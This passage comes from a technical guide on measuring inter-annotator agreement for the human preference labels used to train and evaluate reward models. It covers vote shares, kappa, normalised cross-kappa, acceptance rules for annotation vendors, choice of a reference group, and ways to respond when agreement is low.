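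With DPO, flipping 10% of labels by length reduced accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. The 51.7% figure is probably unstable, since accuracy was higher again at 20%, but the other two methods also lost much more accuracy from length-based flips than from random ones once the rate reached 20%. Dr.DPO's accuracy fell below 50%, so it preferred the wrong response more often than the right one.

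Shared errors are worse for the reward model than random ones, but they lower kappa less. Random errors on 10% of votes would reduce kappa to 64% of its original value, while kappa would not change if all annotators made the same length-based error on 10% of the pairs.

Collecting more votes per comparison doesn't remove an error that annotators share, and can make the wrong label more likely. If 60% of annotators choose a fluent but wrong answer, a majority vote among three annotators chooses it 65% of the time, and a majority vote among five chooses it 68% of the time.

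More elaborate ways of combining votes have a similar weakness. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability from the votes alone and gives reliable annotators more weight. It is typically more accurate than a simple majority, but it assumes annotators make independent errors. A minority with different goals breaks that assumption, and the method may wrongly treat its members as unreliable.

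### Training on vote shares

A reward model can use a split vote without first reducing it to a winner. If z is the share of votes for response A, the loss for that pair is:

loss = −z × log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − z) × log P(B preferred to A)

If 75% of annotators prefer response A, this loss is smallest when the reward model also gives A a 0.75 probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.1. If the team replaces the vote split with the single label "A", the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only other pairs or limits on training keep the gap from growing.

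*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side. With two votes for A, one for B and one tie, A's share is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625.

The vote share doesn't have to be precise, because the loss depends on it linearly. Even single votes, which are always 0 or 1, lead to the right probabilities on average if the reward model sees enough similar pairs. Majority labels exaggerate the preference. When p is 0.75, a majority of three picks A 84% of the time, so the learned reward gap would be 1.7 instead of 1.1.

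Two classification studies seem to disagree about whether to use majority labels. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) found that training on all the votes works better when the model can represent the data well, and gives more accurate probabilities. Majority labels were slower to learn from but more robust when the model fit poorly. In *Quantity vs Quality* (2022), majority labels beat separate votes in every setting, but the experiment measured how well a network recovered a single correct label. The first study is the better guide when the reward model should also learn how annotators split.

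Even with vote shares, a single score gap can't show whether annotators were unsure or split into two groups with firm, opposite views. Zhang and colleagues' reward models often gave one response a clearly higher score even when annotators strongly disagreed. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses vote shares to train a group of reward models, so that the share of models that score a response higher can match the share of people who prefer it.

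### Training on strength of preference

When each pair gets only one vote, the annotator's strength of preference can be used in place of a vote share. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. A tie then counts as 0.5 and a clear preference as 1. They note that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four strengths of preference but treated the top two as identical and discarded the rest.

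Liu and colleagues simulated the labels with a large reward model, converting its score gaps into probabilities and then drawing labels of varying detail. They trained two small reward models on each version and tested them on RewardBench, a separate benchmark:

| Labels used in training | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
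| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie label. But on test pairs from the original dataset, accuracy rose by less than one point, even with exact probabilities.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the tie-free result when up to 75% of the pairs were ties, and the predicted probabilities became much more accurate. Training only on ties failed, because a reward model can fit them all by giving every response the same score.

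In the simulation, the labels are guaranteed to match the underlying probabilities on average, but people's labels may not. An annotator who marks one response as much better is reporting a strong personal preference, and MultiPref's strongly disputed pairs show that this is poor evidence of a consensus. Before training on the assumption that "slightly better" means about 75% agreement, a team should therefore check it on a sample with repeated votes.

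Another option is to require a wider score gap for stronger preferences by subtracting a larger margin from the gap before calculating the loss. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChARM* that collecting these margins from people makes annotation considerably more expensive. They derive the margins from the reward model's confidence instead, which saves money but adds no information about how people disagree.

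### When low agreement makes data useless

A reward model can learn a weak preference from enough independent votes, so preference data with low agreement can still be useful. The number of votes required is roughly inversely proportional to kappa, so data with a kappa of 0.04 needs about ten times as many as data with a kappa of 0.40. The short-story comparisons described earlier had an alpha of 0.04 and only 420 votes on overall preference, far too few to train a reward model.

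No amount of data helps if the votes don't depend on the responses, as when annotators click at random. Nor does more data help a single reward model if two equally large groups of annotators have opposite preferences on every pair, although the votes could still be used to train a separate model for each group. If annotators share the same errors, more data can do harm, whatever the kappa, because it makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

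Low agreement is a bigger problem in a test set than in training data. Suppose 60% of annotators favour the same response on every test pair. A reward model that picks the more popular response on 90% of pairs will match 58% of single votes, and one that picks it on 80% will match 56%. Reliably detecting that two-point difference takes thousands of single votes, even though the second model makes twice as many mistakes as the first.

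## Setting a threshold for a project

A team can set its own threshold by asking people it trusts to label a sample of the project's pairs, then measuring how closely its other annotators match those labels. This takes more work than looking up a band for kappa, but the result reflects how similar in quality the responses in each pair are and how much the instructions leave to the annotators' taste.

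### Decide what the labels are for

A reward model can average out random disagreement with enough votes, but it learns whatever habits its annotators share. A threshold for training data should therefore be based mainly on whether annotators tend to prefer the same responses as the trusted group. How often they agree with one another matters less, because it mostly determines how many votes the team needs.

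Disagreement on individual pairs matters less when the goal is to compare models. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two groups often disagreed, but their votes ranked the dataset's six models in the same order. That was partly luck, because switching groups typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 28% chance that such a switch would change a ranking of six models and an 86% chance for ten. A team that compares models should therefore start by deciding the smallest difference in win rate it needs to detect.

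Screening annotators requires a score for each person, which a kappa for the whole dataset doesn't provide. Screening may also help the reward model less than a team expects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out workers with poor agreement did not improve the reward model.

### Fix the calculation

Before annotators vote, the team should write down the agreement coefficient, the tie rule and what the labels refer to. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked research reports written by AI systems. They agreed on 55.0% of pairs when a tie against a win counted as a disagreement, and on 82.9% under a more lenient rule. (The paper says the lenient rule gave these cases half credit, but that could add at most 22.5 points, so the calculation probably gave full credit.) With a threshold of 70%, these experts would pass only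 under the lenient rule.

### Sort the pairs before anyone labels them

In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. Without ties, those rates correspond to kappas of 0.30 and 0.60 for the same people. A single floor for all pairs would mostly measure the mix, so the team should sort them into three kinds:

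- planted clear pairs, where the team knows which response is better because it deliberately damaged the other one;
- checkable pairs, where a careful annotator can settle the choice by looking up a fact, running code or rereading the prompt's instructions;
- matters of taste, where both responses are sound but differ in tone, length or emphasis.

The people who sort the pairs should not see any votes. If they do, they will tend to explain away disagreement by calling the disputed pairs matters of taste.

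Planted pairs have a right answer, so the team should measure accuracy. Kappa would run into the kappa paradox, as it did in *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots use remembered preferences. In a quality check of 200 items, one annotator accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Their kappa was zero even though they agreed on 199 items.

### Have a reference group label a pilot twice over

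Two members of the reference group should judge every pilot pair independently, because calculating the group's kappa requires at least two votes per pair. A few days later, each member should rejudge a random sample of their own pairs. As shown earlier, people who judge independently can't, on average, agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves, so the repeat rate limits how much agreement the team can require of other annotators. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their "slightly better" choices so inconsistently that the researchers tested models only on pairs that participants had called "much better".

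The members should vote before they discuss anything. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other, and annotators working alone could not meet a minimum agreement rate based on that figure.

The pilot should also be a random sample within each kind of pair. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the labelling company Scale AI mixed in benchmark items on which several trusted annotators had agreed. Such items are useful for screening annotators, but they are easier than ordinary items, so a threshold based on them would be too high.

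### Why Wong and colleagues reject absolute thresholds

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, explain how to use a second group of annotators as a benchmark. They argue that a fixed minimum kappa, such as 0.6, suits older annotation projects, in which two graduate students followed detailed guidelines on a balanced set of items. Most labels now come from crowdworkers with varied cultures and training, many tasks are subjective, and many datasets contain few examples of the category of interest. All three changes tend to lower kappa. The paper gives typical values of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging toxic comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for preference and satisfaction ratings.

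Wong and colleagues also think the fixed standard has backfired. As it became harder to meet, researchers stopped reporting kappa, and it was never reported for some of the best-known datasets in machine learning, including ImageNet. Many researchers measure accuracy against an answer key instead, which assumes each item has a correct answer. Even a perfect annotator can't score 100% if the people who wrote the key disagreed among themselves.

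They suggest having another group label the same items instead. Item difficulty and category balance then affect both groups, so a difference between the groups is easier to interpret than a single kappa.

### Cross-kappa and its normalised form

Cross-kappa measures agreement between two groups. It compares every label from one group with every label that the other group gave to the same item, and ignores comparisons within a group:

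cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between groups / disagreement expected by chance)

The chance term compares every label from one group with every label from the other, whether or not the two labels are for the same item. When each group gives one label per item, cross-kappa equals Cohen's kappa.

For preference comparisons with two labels and randomly assigned sides, let p be the share of the first group that prefers response 1 on a given pair and q the share of the second group. Then:

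cross-kappa = average over pairs of (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

If the groups have identical opinions, p equals q on every pair and cross-kappa equals each group's own kappa. Two groups with the same tastes can therefore have a low cross-kappa simply because the pairs are close. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the square root of the product of the two kappas:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa of group 1 × kappa of group 2)

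The normalisation is adapted from a 1904 formula by the psychologist Charles Spearman, which estimates how strongly two quantities would correlate without measurement error. For two-label comparisons, the normalised value is the correlation between the groups' margins, 2p − 1 and 2q − 1. It is 1 if the groups lean the same way in the same proportions, and 0 if their leanings are unrelated. Sampling error can raise an estimate above 1.

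The paper tests these measures on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos, by annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur:

| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

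Agreement on awe was too low to pass any conventional threshold, yet annotators in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur saw awe in broadly the same videos. Annotators in Kuala Lumpur agreed well about contentment, with a kappa above 0.6, but their labels were unrelated to those from Mexico City.

### Two vendors and one reference group

Suppose a reference group has a kappa of 0.42 on a pilot, and two vendors label the same pairs:

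| | Own kappa | Cross-kappa with the reference group | Calculation | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor one | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 / √(0.42 × 0.38) | 0.90 |
| Vendor two | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 / √(0.42 × 0.60) | 0.60 |

A fixed agreement threshold of 0.6 would accept vendor two but reject both vendor one and the reference group. However, vendor two's annotators agree largely because they share a preference that the reference group doesn't, perhaps for longer answers.

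Raw agreement with the reference group barely shows the problem, because vendor one's votes match a reference vote 68% of the time and vendor two's match 65%. The gap widens with more votes per pair, since extra votes average out vendor one's noise but don't change vendor two's taste, which differs from the reference group's. With one vote per pair, the correlation with the reference group's margin is 0.56 for vendor one and 0.46 for vendor two. With three votes, the correlations are 0.73 and 0.54, and with unlimited votes they would be 0.90 and 0.60.

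Wong and colleagues mention another version for comparisons with experts, which divides cross-kappa by the experts' kappa alone and gives 0.86 and 0.71 here. A vendor's consistency also raises its score in that version, making the score less effective at exposing a shared habit.

OpenAI's 2019 project produced a similar contrast. Annotators chose the best of four outputs, so chance agreement was 25%. On one task, they agreed with each other 38% of the time and with the project's researchers 44% of the time. On another, the figures were 46% and 38%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the researchers agreed among themselves about 60% of the time. If that held for both tasks, the normalised values are about 0.89 and 0.48, so the annotators matched the researchers less well on the task where they agreed more with each other. Both values are rough because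 the researcher-annotator figures have a margin of five points.

A low cross-kappa can also mislead if it isn't normalised. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading language models labelled 90 entries with a kappa of 0.60, while the best agreement between a model and the human expert was about 0.26. The paper concludes that the models formed a consensus only weakly related to the human readers' labels. But the human readers' kappa with each other was only 0.17, so the normalised cross-kappa is 0.26 / √(0.17 × 0.60), or 0.81. Unreliable human labels could explain much of the gap between 0.60 and 0.26, although the normalised estimate is very uncertain, partly because the two human sources were a non-expert and a professional team rather than members of one group.

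### How many pairs the pilot needs

For a kappa from two votes per pair, the usual large-sample 95% interval extends this far on either side of the estimate:

half-width = 1.96 × √(raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / number of pairs) / (1 − chance agreement)

Medical studies use this formula both to plan a sample, as in *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, and to report uncertainty afterwards, as in *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*. With 71% raw agreement and 50% chance agreement, kappa is 0.42:

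| Doubly labelled pairs | Half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.24 to 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.33 to 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.36 to 0.48 |

If annotators' kappa on 100 pairs is 0.42, their true agreement could be anywhere from "fair" to the top of "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. Halving the width of that confidence interval requires four times as many pairs.

Lower agreement also means that more items are needed to estimate kappa with the same precision. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives a sample size of 784 items for a precision of 0.05 when kappa is 0.70 and the two labels are equally common. The 0.05 is the half-width of the confidence interval, although the article defines precision as the full width. At a kappa of 0.42, the same precision takes about 1,270 pairs.

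Normalised cross-kappa is less certain than kappa because it combines three estimates. If two people from each group label every pair, vendor one's 0.90 has a half-width of roughly 0.15 with 400 pairs and 0.10 with 1,000. A team can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which means repeatedly sampling pairs from the pilot, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the value each time. Each sampled pair should keep all its votes. *PairPref* did this 5,000 times, keeping related judgments together. For weighted kappa on ordered scales, *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends planning by simulation because formulas are rarely available.

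None of these intervals accounts for chance in which annotators took part. Wong and colleagues note that the usual methods assume a fixed pool of annotators, but annotators in their three cities sometimes differed greatly on the same items. A vendor should therefore spread the pilot across many of the people who will do the main work, rather than assign it to its best few.

### Write an acceptance rule

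If a rule only requires the measured kappa to reach the floor, a vendor whose true kappa equals the floor will fail about half the time. A rule with three outcomes handles uncertainty better:

- accept the labels if the whole 95% interval lies above the floor;
- reject them if the whole interval lies below it;
- otherwise, label more pairs and decide on the combined results.

The floor has to be well below the kappa the team hopes for. If the floor is 0.30 and a vendor's true kappa is 0.38, the vendor has only an even chance of passing at the first attempt with about 510 pairs, and needs about 1,050 for an 80% chance. The team should also decide beforehand how many extensions to allow, since each new attempt gives a poor vendor another chance to pass.

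Rules for individual annotators need the same check. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses a pass mark of 80% on 20 practice pairs. An annotator whose true rate is 80% would pass 63% of the time, and one whose true rate is 70% would pass 24% of the time.

The deep-research team also included planted pairs as 5% of each batch and paused annotators whose accuracy on them fell below 80% within a window of 50 items. If the window covers 50 items of any kind, it contains two or three planted pairs, so a single mistake on them triggers a pause. If it covers 50 planted pairs, an annotator has to judge 1,000 pairs to fill it, nearly as many as the average annotator judged in the whole project.

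### An illustrative specification

The following specification is invented. Suppose the reference group's kappa is 0.56 on checkable pairs and 0.28 on matters of taste.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a reward model on 30,000 pairs, most with one vote |
| Labels | Annotators must choose a response, and can also mark the difference as negligible |
| Coding | Software randomly names one response "response 1" and shuffles the screen order separately for each annotator |
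| Pilot | 100 planted pairs, 500 checkable pairs and 500 matters of taste |
| Votes | Two per pair from a reference group of 12, and two from at least 20 of the vendor's annotators |
| Planted pairs | At least 180 of the vendor's 200 votes correct |
| Checkable pairs | Normalised cross-kappa above 0.75 and vendor's kappa above 0.28 |
| Matters of taste | Normalised cross-kappa above 0.60 and vendor's kappa above 0.14 |
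| Uncertainty | Apply the three-outcome rule to every kappa and normalised value, with one extension of 500 pairs of the kind in doubt |
| Warning sign | Investigate if the vendor's kappa exceeds the reference group's by more than 0.15 |
| Monitoring | Plant 5% of pairs in each weekly batch of 2,000, and collect a second vote on another 10% |
| Review | Run a new pilot when the response model changes, and at least every three months |

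The kappa floors are half the reference group's values, which means the team is willing to buy up to about twice as many votes as it would need from the reference group. The floors of 0.75 and 0.60 for the normalised value are judgment calls, since Wong and colleagues do not propose a minimum. The floor is lower for taste because a low kappa makes the normalised value less certain, and the team would reject many good vendors if it used 0.75.

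Wong and colleagues advise that a kappa far above the trusted group's may indicate collusion or guidelines that oversimplify the task. A much lower kappa may reflect a more diverse group of annotators, unclear guidelines or weaker qualifications.

Now suppose both vendors get 190 of the 200 planted votes right. The other results below average out to the figures in the earlier comparison, and the intervals are approximate.

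| | Vendor's kappa | Cross-kappa | Normalised | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor one, checkable | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Vendor one, taste | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.66 to 1.11 |
| Vendor two, checkable | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Vendor two, taste | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.57 |

Vendor one passes. Vendor two's result on checkable pairs is inconclusive, but it fails on taste, where its kappa is also high enough to trigger the warning. Vendor two failed on taste despite good accuracy on planted pairs, since annotators can spot a damaged response and still have unusual tastes.

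The pilot needs 2,200 votes from the reference group, which take about 183 hours at five minutes per vote, not counting repeats. After the pilot, the second votes in one weekly batch give a kappa accurate to only about ±0.13. The team should therefore judge the vendor on five weeks of combined data, which narrows the interval to about ±0.06.

### Check the floors against the trained model, then keep reviewing them

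The floors are guesses until the team has trained a model on the labels. The team can test them by training reward models on equal numbers of votes from batches that passed by different margins, then comparing the models on pairs that the reference group labelled several times. If batches just above the floor work as well as the best ones, the floor may be too high. In the summarisation project, low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still worth including, so a strict floor can discard useful data.

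Targeted tests can also reveal faults that don't show up in overall accuracy. The same researchers had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When an edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A team that finds such a length bias should check whether the annotators' votes already show it before changing the floor.

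The last test of a threshold is how well the finished model performs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta tested each new version of its social chatbots on users for seven days, and that seven of eight versions increased engagement. Engagement is a questionable target for most assistants, but a team can run the same kind of trial and measure the outcome it cares about.

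Agreement floors also go out of date. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using successively better versions of the model to generate the responses. The share of pairs that annotators called negligibly different or were unsure about rose sharply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference data, and prompts that became more complex as the model improved. Such changes can lower or raise kappa without any change in the annotators. Hwang and colleagues likewise found much higher agreement when comparing three systems of clearly different quality than when comparing all six, several of which were similar.

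A team can check whether pairs have become harder or annotators have changed by having annotators regularly relabel a fixed set of old comparisons. The summarisation project included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches and tracked how often annotators preferred one source. The rate stayed roughly constant, so there was little sign that their standards had drifted. If agreement falls on new pairs but holds steady on the fixed set, the new pairs are probably harder, and the reference group should label a sample of them to set new floors. The normalised value usually needs less adjustment than kappa because closer pairs also lower the reference group's kappa.

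### Who should choose the reference group

A normalised value of 1 means that a vendor reproduces the reference group's judgments, including its prejudices and mistakes. This is the main weakness of the method, and a larger pilot doesn't fix it.

How good a set of labels looks can depend on which group of annotators it is compared with. Jha found that three language models acting as judges matched the crowdworkers' majority about 4 to 7 percentage points more often than the experts'. On pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

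Jha treats those reversals as a sign that the two groups differ, but some would occur even if they didn't. In the earlier mixed set of pairs, when two panels of two people from the same pool were each unanimous, they would pick opposite winners about 10% of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable because MultiPref allows ties. A normalised cross-kappa would be a better test of whether experts and crowdworkers have different tastes.

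Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right annotators depend on why their judgments count:

- If annotators extend the developer's own judgment, the developer can choose people who share its views and overrule them. This can suit questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral.
- If annotators provide evidence about facts, such as a drug dose, the developer should choose people with relevant expertise.
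- If annotators provide evidence about a community's standards, such as what it finds offensive, they should represent that community.
- If annotators have authority to decide a contested question, such as how a chatbot should handle a political controversy, they should be a random, representative sample of the public.

InstructGPT's developers followed the first approach, favouring applicants who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. Coyne thinks such a filter defeats the purpose when annotators are supposed to represent the public, because it removes people whose views differ from the developer's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* concedes that researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, and that affected groups should help define good behaviour.

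Coyne also considers agreement measures inappropriate when annotators represent a population. That is a good reason not to set a minimum kappa, since a representative sample of a divided public should disagree. It is a weaker objection to cross-kappa, because two random samples of the same public should have a normalised cross-kappa close to 1 even if each sample has a kappa of 0.10. A much lower value would suggest that recruitment or instructions differed between the samples.

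For a product with many kinds of users, one reference group may not be enough. The team can recruit separate groups for checkable questions and matters of taste, and describe how it chose each one. It should choose the members before seeing any votes. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, the researchers formed a reference group of five by dropping a sixth annotator, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the remaining five. That person may have been careless or the only one of the six with a taste that many users share.

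The vendor should have no say in who belongs to the group, because it could pick people who resemble its own annotators. The engineers who need the data also benefit from a group that is easy to match. Someone responsible for how the finished model affects its users is better placed to choose the group, with advice from experts on checkable questions and from users on matters of taste.

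## Responding when agreement falls short

Some ways of raising a low kappa don't improve the labels. The right response depends on why the annotators disagree, so a team should diagnose the cause first.

### Clearer instructions

Clearer instructions help when annotators interpret the question differently, as in the hate-speech experiment described earlier. Even so, Röttger and colleagues don't recommend detailed guidelines for every project. Detailed guidelines are meant to get annotators to apply one belief, which suits a company whose model has to follow a content policy. A team that wants to learn what different people believe should leave the question open and treat disagreement as a result. Not choosing between these approaches is the worst option, because the resulting labels neither reflect one standard nor show the range of opinion.

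If the project has a single standard, a disagreement means an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having annotators record which guideline they relied on for each item, which helps distinguish these causes. If annotators often cite the same rule and reach opposite answers, the rule is probably unclear. If they cite different rules, the guidelines may need an order of priority.

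Adding examples is probably safer than adding rules. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that representative examples and extra context brought people's and AI models' scores closer together, while more complex rubrics tended to push them apart. This is only indirect evidence about agreement between two people.

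Sometimes annotators disagree because they lack knowledge, and better wording can't fix that. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of health chatbots, evaluators were confident judging clarity and relevance but found accuracy difficult to judge. The researchers concluded that experts should judge accuracy with a separate rubric.

After changing the instructions, the team also has to relabel the old comparisons or keep the old and new labels apart, because annotators used different criteria for each set.

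### Splitting "better" into criteria

An experiment in *LMUnit* (2024) tested how much it helps to break an overall preference into parts. Fifteen experienced annotators, in three groups, chose between responses to 20 queries. The first group had no guidance. The second group assessed each response against a five-point quality specification before choosing. The third group began by answering four to eight yes-or-no tests that four experienced annotators had written for each query.

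| Preparation for the choice | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0.04 | 3 of 20 |
| General quality specification | 67% | 0.32 | 7 of 20 |
| Tests written for the query | 77% | 0.52 | 11 of 20 |

(The paper gives agreement as 71%, 80% and 86%. Its counts of unanimous and closely split queries reproduce those figures exactly if each group had five people and "agreement" means the average share who sided with the majority. The raw agreement in the table follows from the same counts.)

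The gain is large, though twenty queries is a small sample and the groups contained different people. Its meaning is less clear, because annotators in the third group chose the response that passed more tests 89% of the time, so they had largely handed the decision to the four people who wrote the tests. If those four overlooked something important, all five annotators would probably overlook it too.

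Tests for each query are also expensive, because a project with 30,000 prompts would need 120,000 to 240,000 of them. The general specification produced more than half of the gain in kappa, and a team writes it only once.

*Consultation Checklists* (2022) reports much higher agreement when evaluators of medical notes used a checklist than an earlier study found without one, although the two studies used different data. This method works best when annotators can verify each item, as with the near-perfect agreement on professional work described earlier.

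Scoring criteria separately doesn't settle how much each should count. Hwang and colleagues found that experts' overall rankings of research reports matched their own scores on individual criteria closely for some experts and poorly for others. A team that replaces the overall question with a sum of criterion scores may therefore produce rankings that don't match its annotators' preferences. If annotators agree on the criteria but weigh them differently, someone has to set the weights as a matter of policy, or the team has to accept the disagreement.

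### A tie or "cannot say" option

Annotators should have separate options for "tie", when they judge the responses to be about equal, and "cannot say", when they lack the knowledge or have no view. A forced choice hides the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, and extra votes can't recover a preference that nobody holds. Ties can be used in training, but a pair marked "cannot say" should go to another annotator.

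Some annotators may use these options to avoid hard decisions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But some of those annotators may have had harder material, since different experts judged different types of painting. A team should track each person's tie rate and have others judge the same pairs before deciding that someone is avoiding the choice.

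### Changing the interface

A new interface can lower agreement, at least at first. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) studied six trained annotators at Google who had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries. After interviewing them, the researchers built an interface that was easier to read and could highlight matching words in the article and the summaries. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46 with the new interface.

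When the interface changed, annotators were also asked to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked, and they moved to a new batch of articles. Kappa was 0.52 on the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. All six annotators called the highlighting tool useful, but one of them never used it. To find out whether an interface helps, a team should try both versions on the same pairs, allow time for practice, and check how annotators use the interface as well as what they think of it.

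### Expert annotators

Experts are worth their cost when other annotators miss errors, but they can also disagree firmly with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight qualities. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, but their intraclass correlations still ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean none.

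Agreement was lowest on how well a response set boundaries and stated the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses 2 out of 5 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues call such conflicts irreducible. More practice would not have resolved this one, but the developer could have resolved it by setting a rule. If the rule is that the chatbot must say it is an AI, annotators can easily check whether it did. The study also used ratings, so some of the disagreement came from differences in how strict annotators were, a problem that comparisons avoid.

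### Retraining and removing annotators

Retraining suits annotators who misunderstand a rule or whose standards have drifted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends using calibration tasks and periodic audits to detect drift. In its 2019 project, OpenAI gave annotators about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labelled. By Coyne's reasoning, this approach suits a project with a house style but not one whose annotators represent the public.

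A team should remove annotators for failing checks, not for disagreeing. *DARC* (2026) describes a protocol that mixes attention checks and quality-control items into preference labelling while treating annotator disagreement as information. Even sound checks can remove a lot of data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the researchers excluded 151 of 972 judgments (16%) because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. A team should define "abnormal" before collecting votes, because otherwise it can end up excluding judgments for being unusual.

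### Higher agreement from a shared suggestion

Showing annotators the same AI suggestion raises their agreement whether or not the suggestion is right. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to label the themes in 200 quotations from community conversations, with five workers per quotation. Without help, the five workers unanimously applied only 8% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. When the interface highlighted those labels in advance, the figure rose to 38%.

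The workers felt more confident but didn't become faster. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as before, so such checks would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4's average F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers scored it against labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

This was a classification task, but the same risk applies to comparisons, so annotators whose votes count towards an agreement figure should work without suggestions.

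### Agreement Without Alignment

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, October 2026) tested whether clearer criteria can raise agreement without improving the scores. The judges were AI models, not human annotators, and they scored single items instead of comparing pairs.

The panel's five judges were three of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored items from three benchmarks that already had human labels: 400 news summaries (SummEval), 1,000 medical responses (HealthBench) and 360 chatbot replies (USR Topical-Chat).

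Han and Kim wanted to repair each rubric using only the judges' disagreements:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics for summaries and chatbot replies into separate clauses. For HealthBench, the existing 34 criteria served as clauses, for a total of 75.
2. The five judges applied every clause to 20% of the items.
3. For each quality, the editor rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, up to five clauses or half the total, whichever was lower. It had the disputed items and the judges' reasons, and attached clear examples where the judges had been unanimous.
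4. The judges scored the remaining items with the original and edited rubrics.

As a control, the editor rewrote the same number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric. Without this control, a gain might only have meant that almost any edit with examples helps. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation, recording them under their own version control rather than in an outside registry. They counted a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

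| Benchmark | Change in alpha among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical responses | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chatbot replies | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The last column uses a different measure for each benchmark: a rank correlation with expert ratings for the summaries, an F1 score for the medical responses, and another rank correlation for the chatbot replies.

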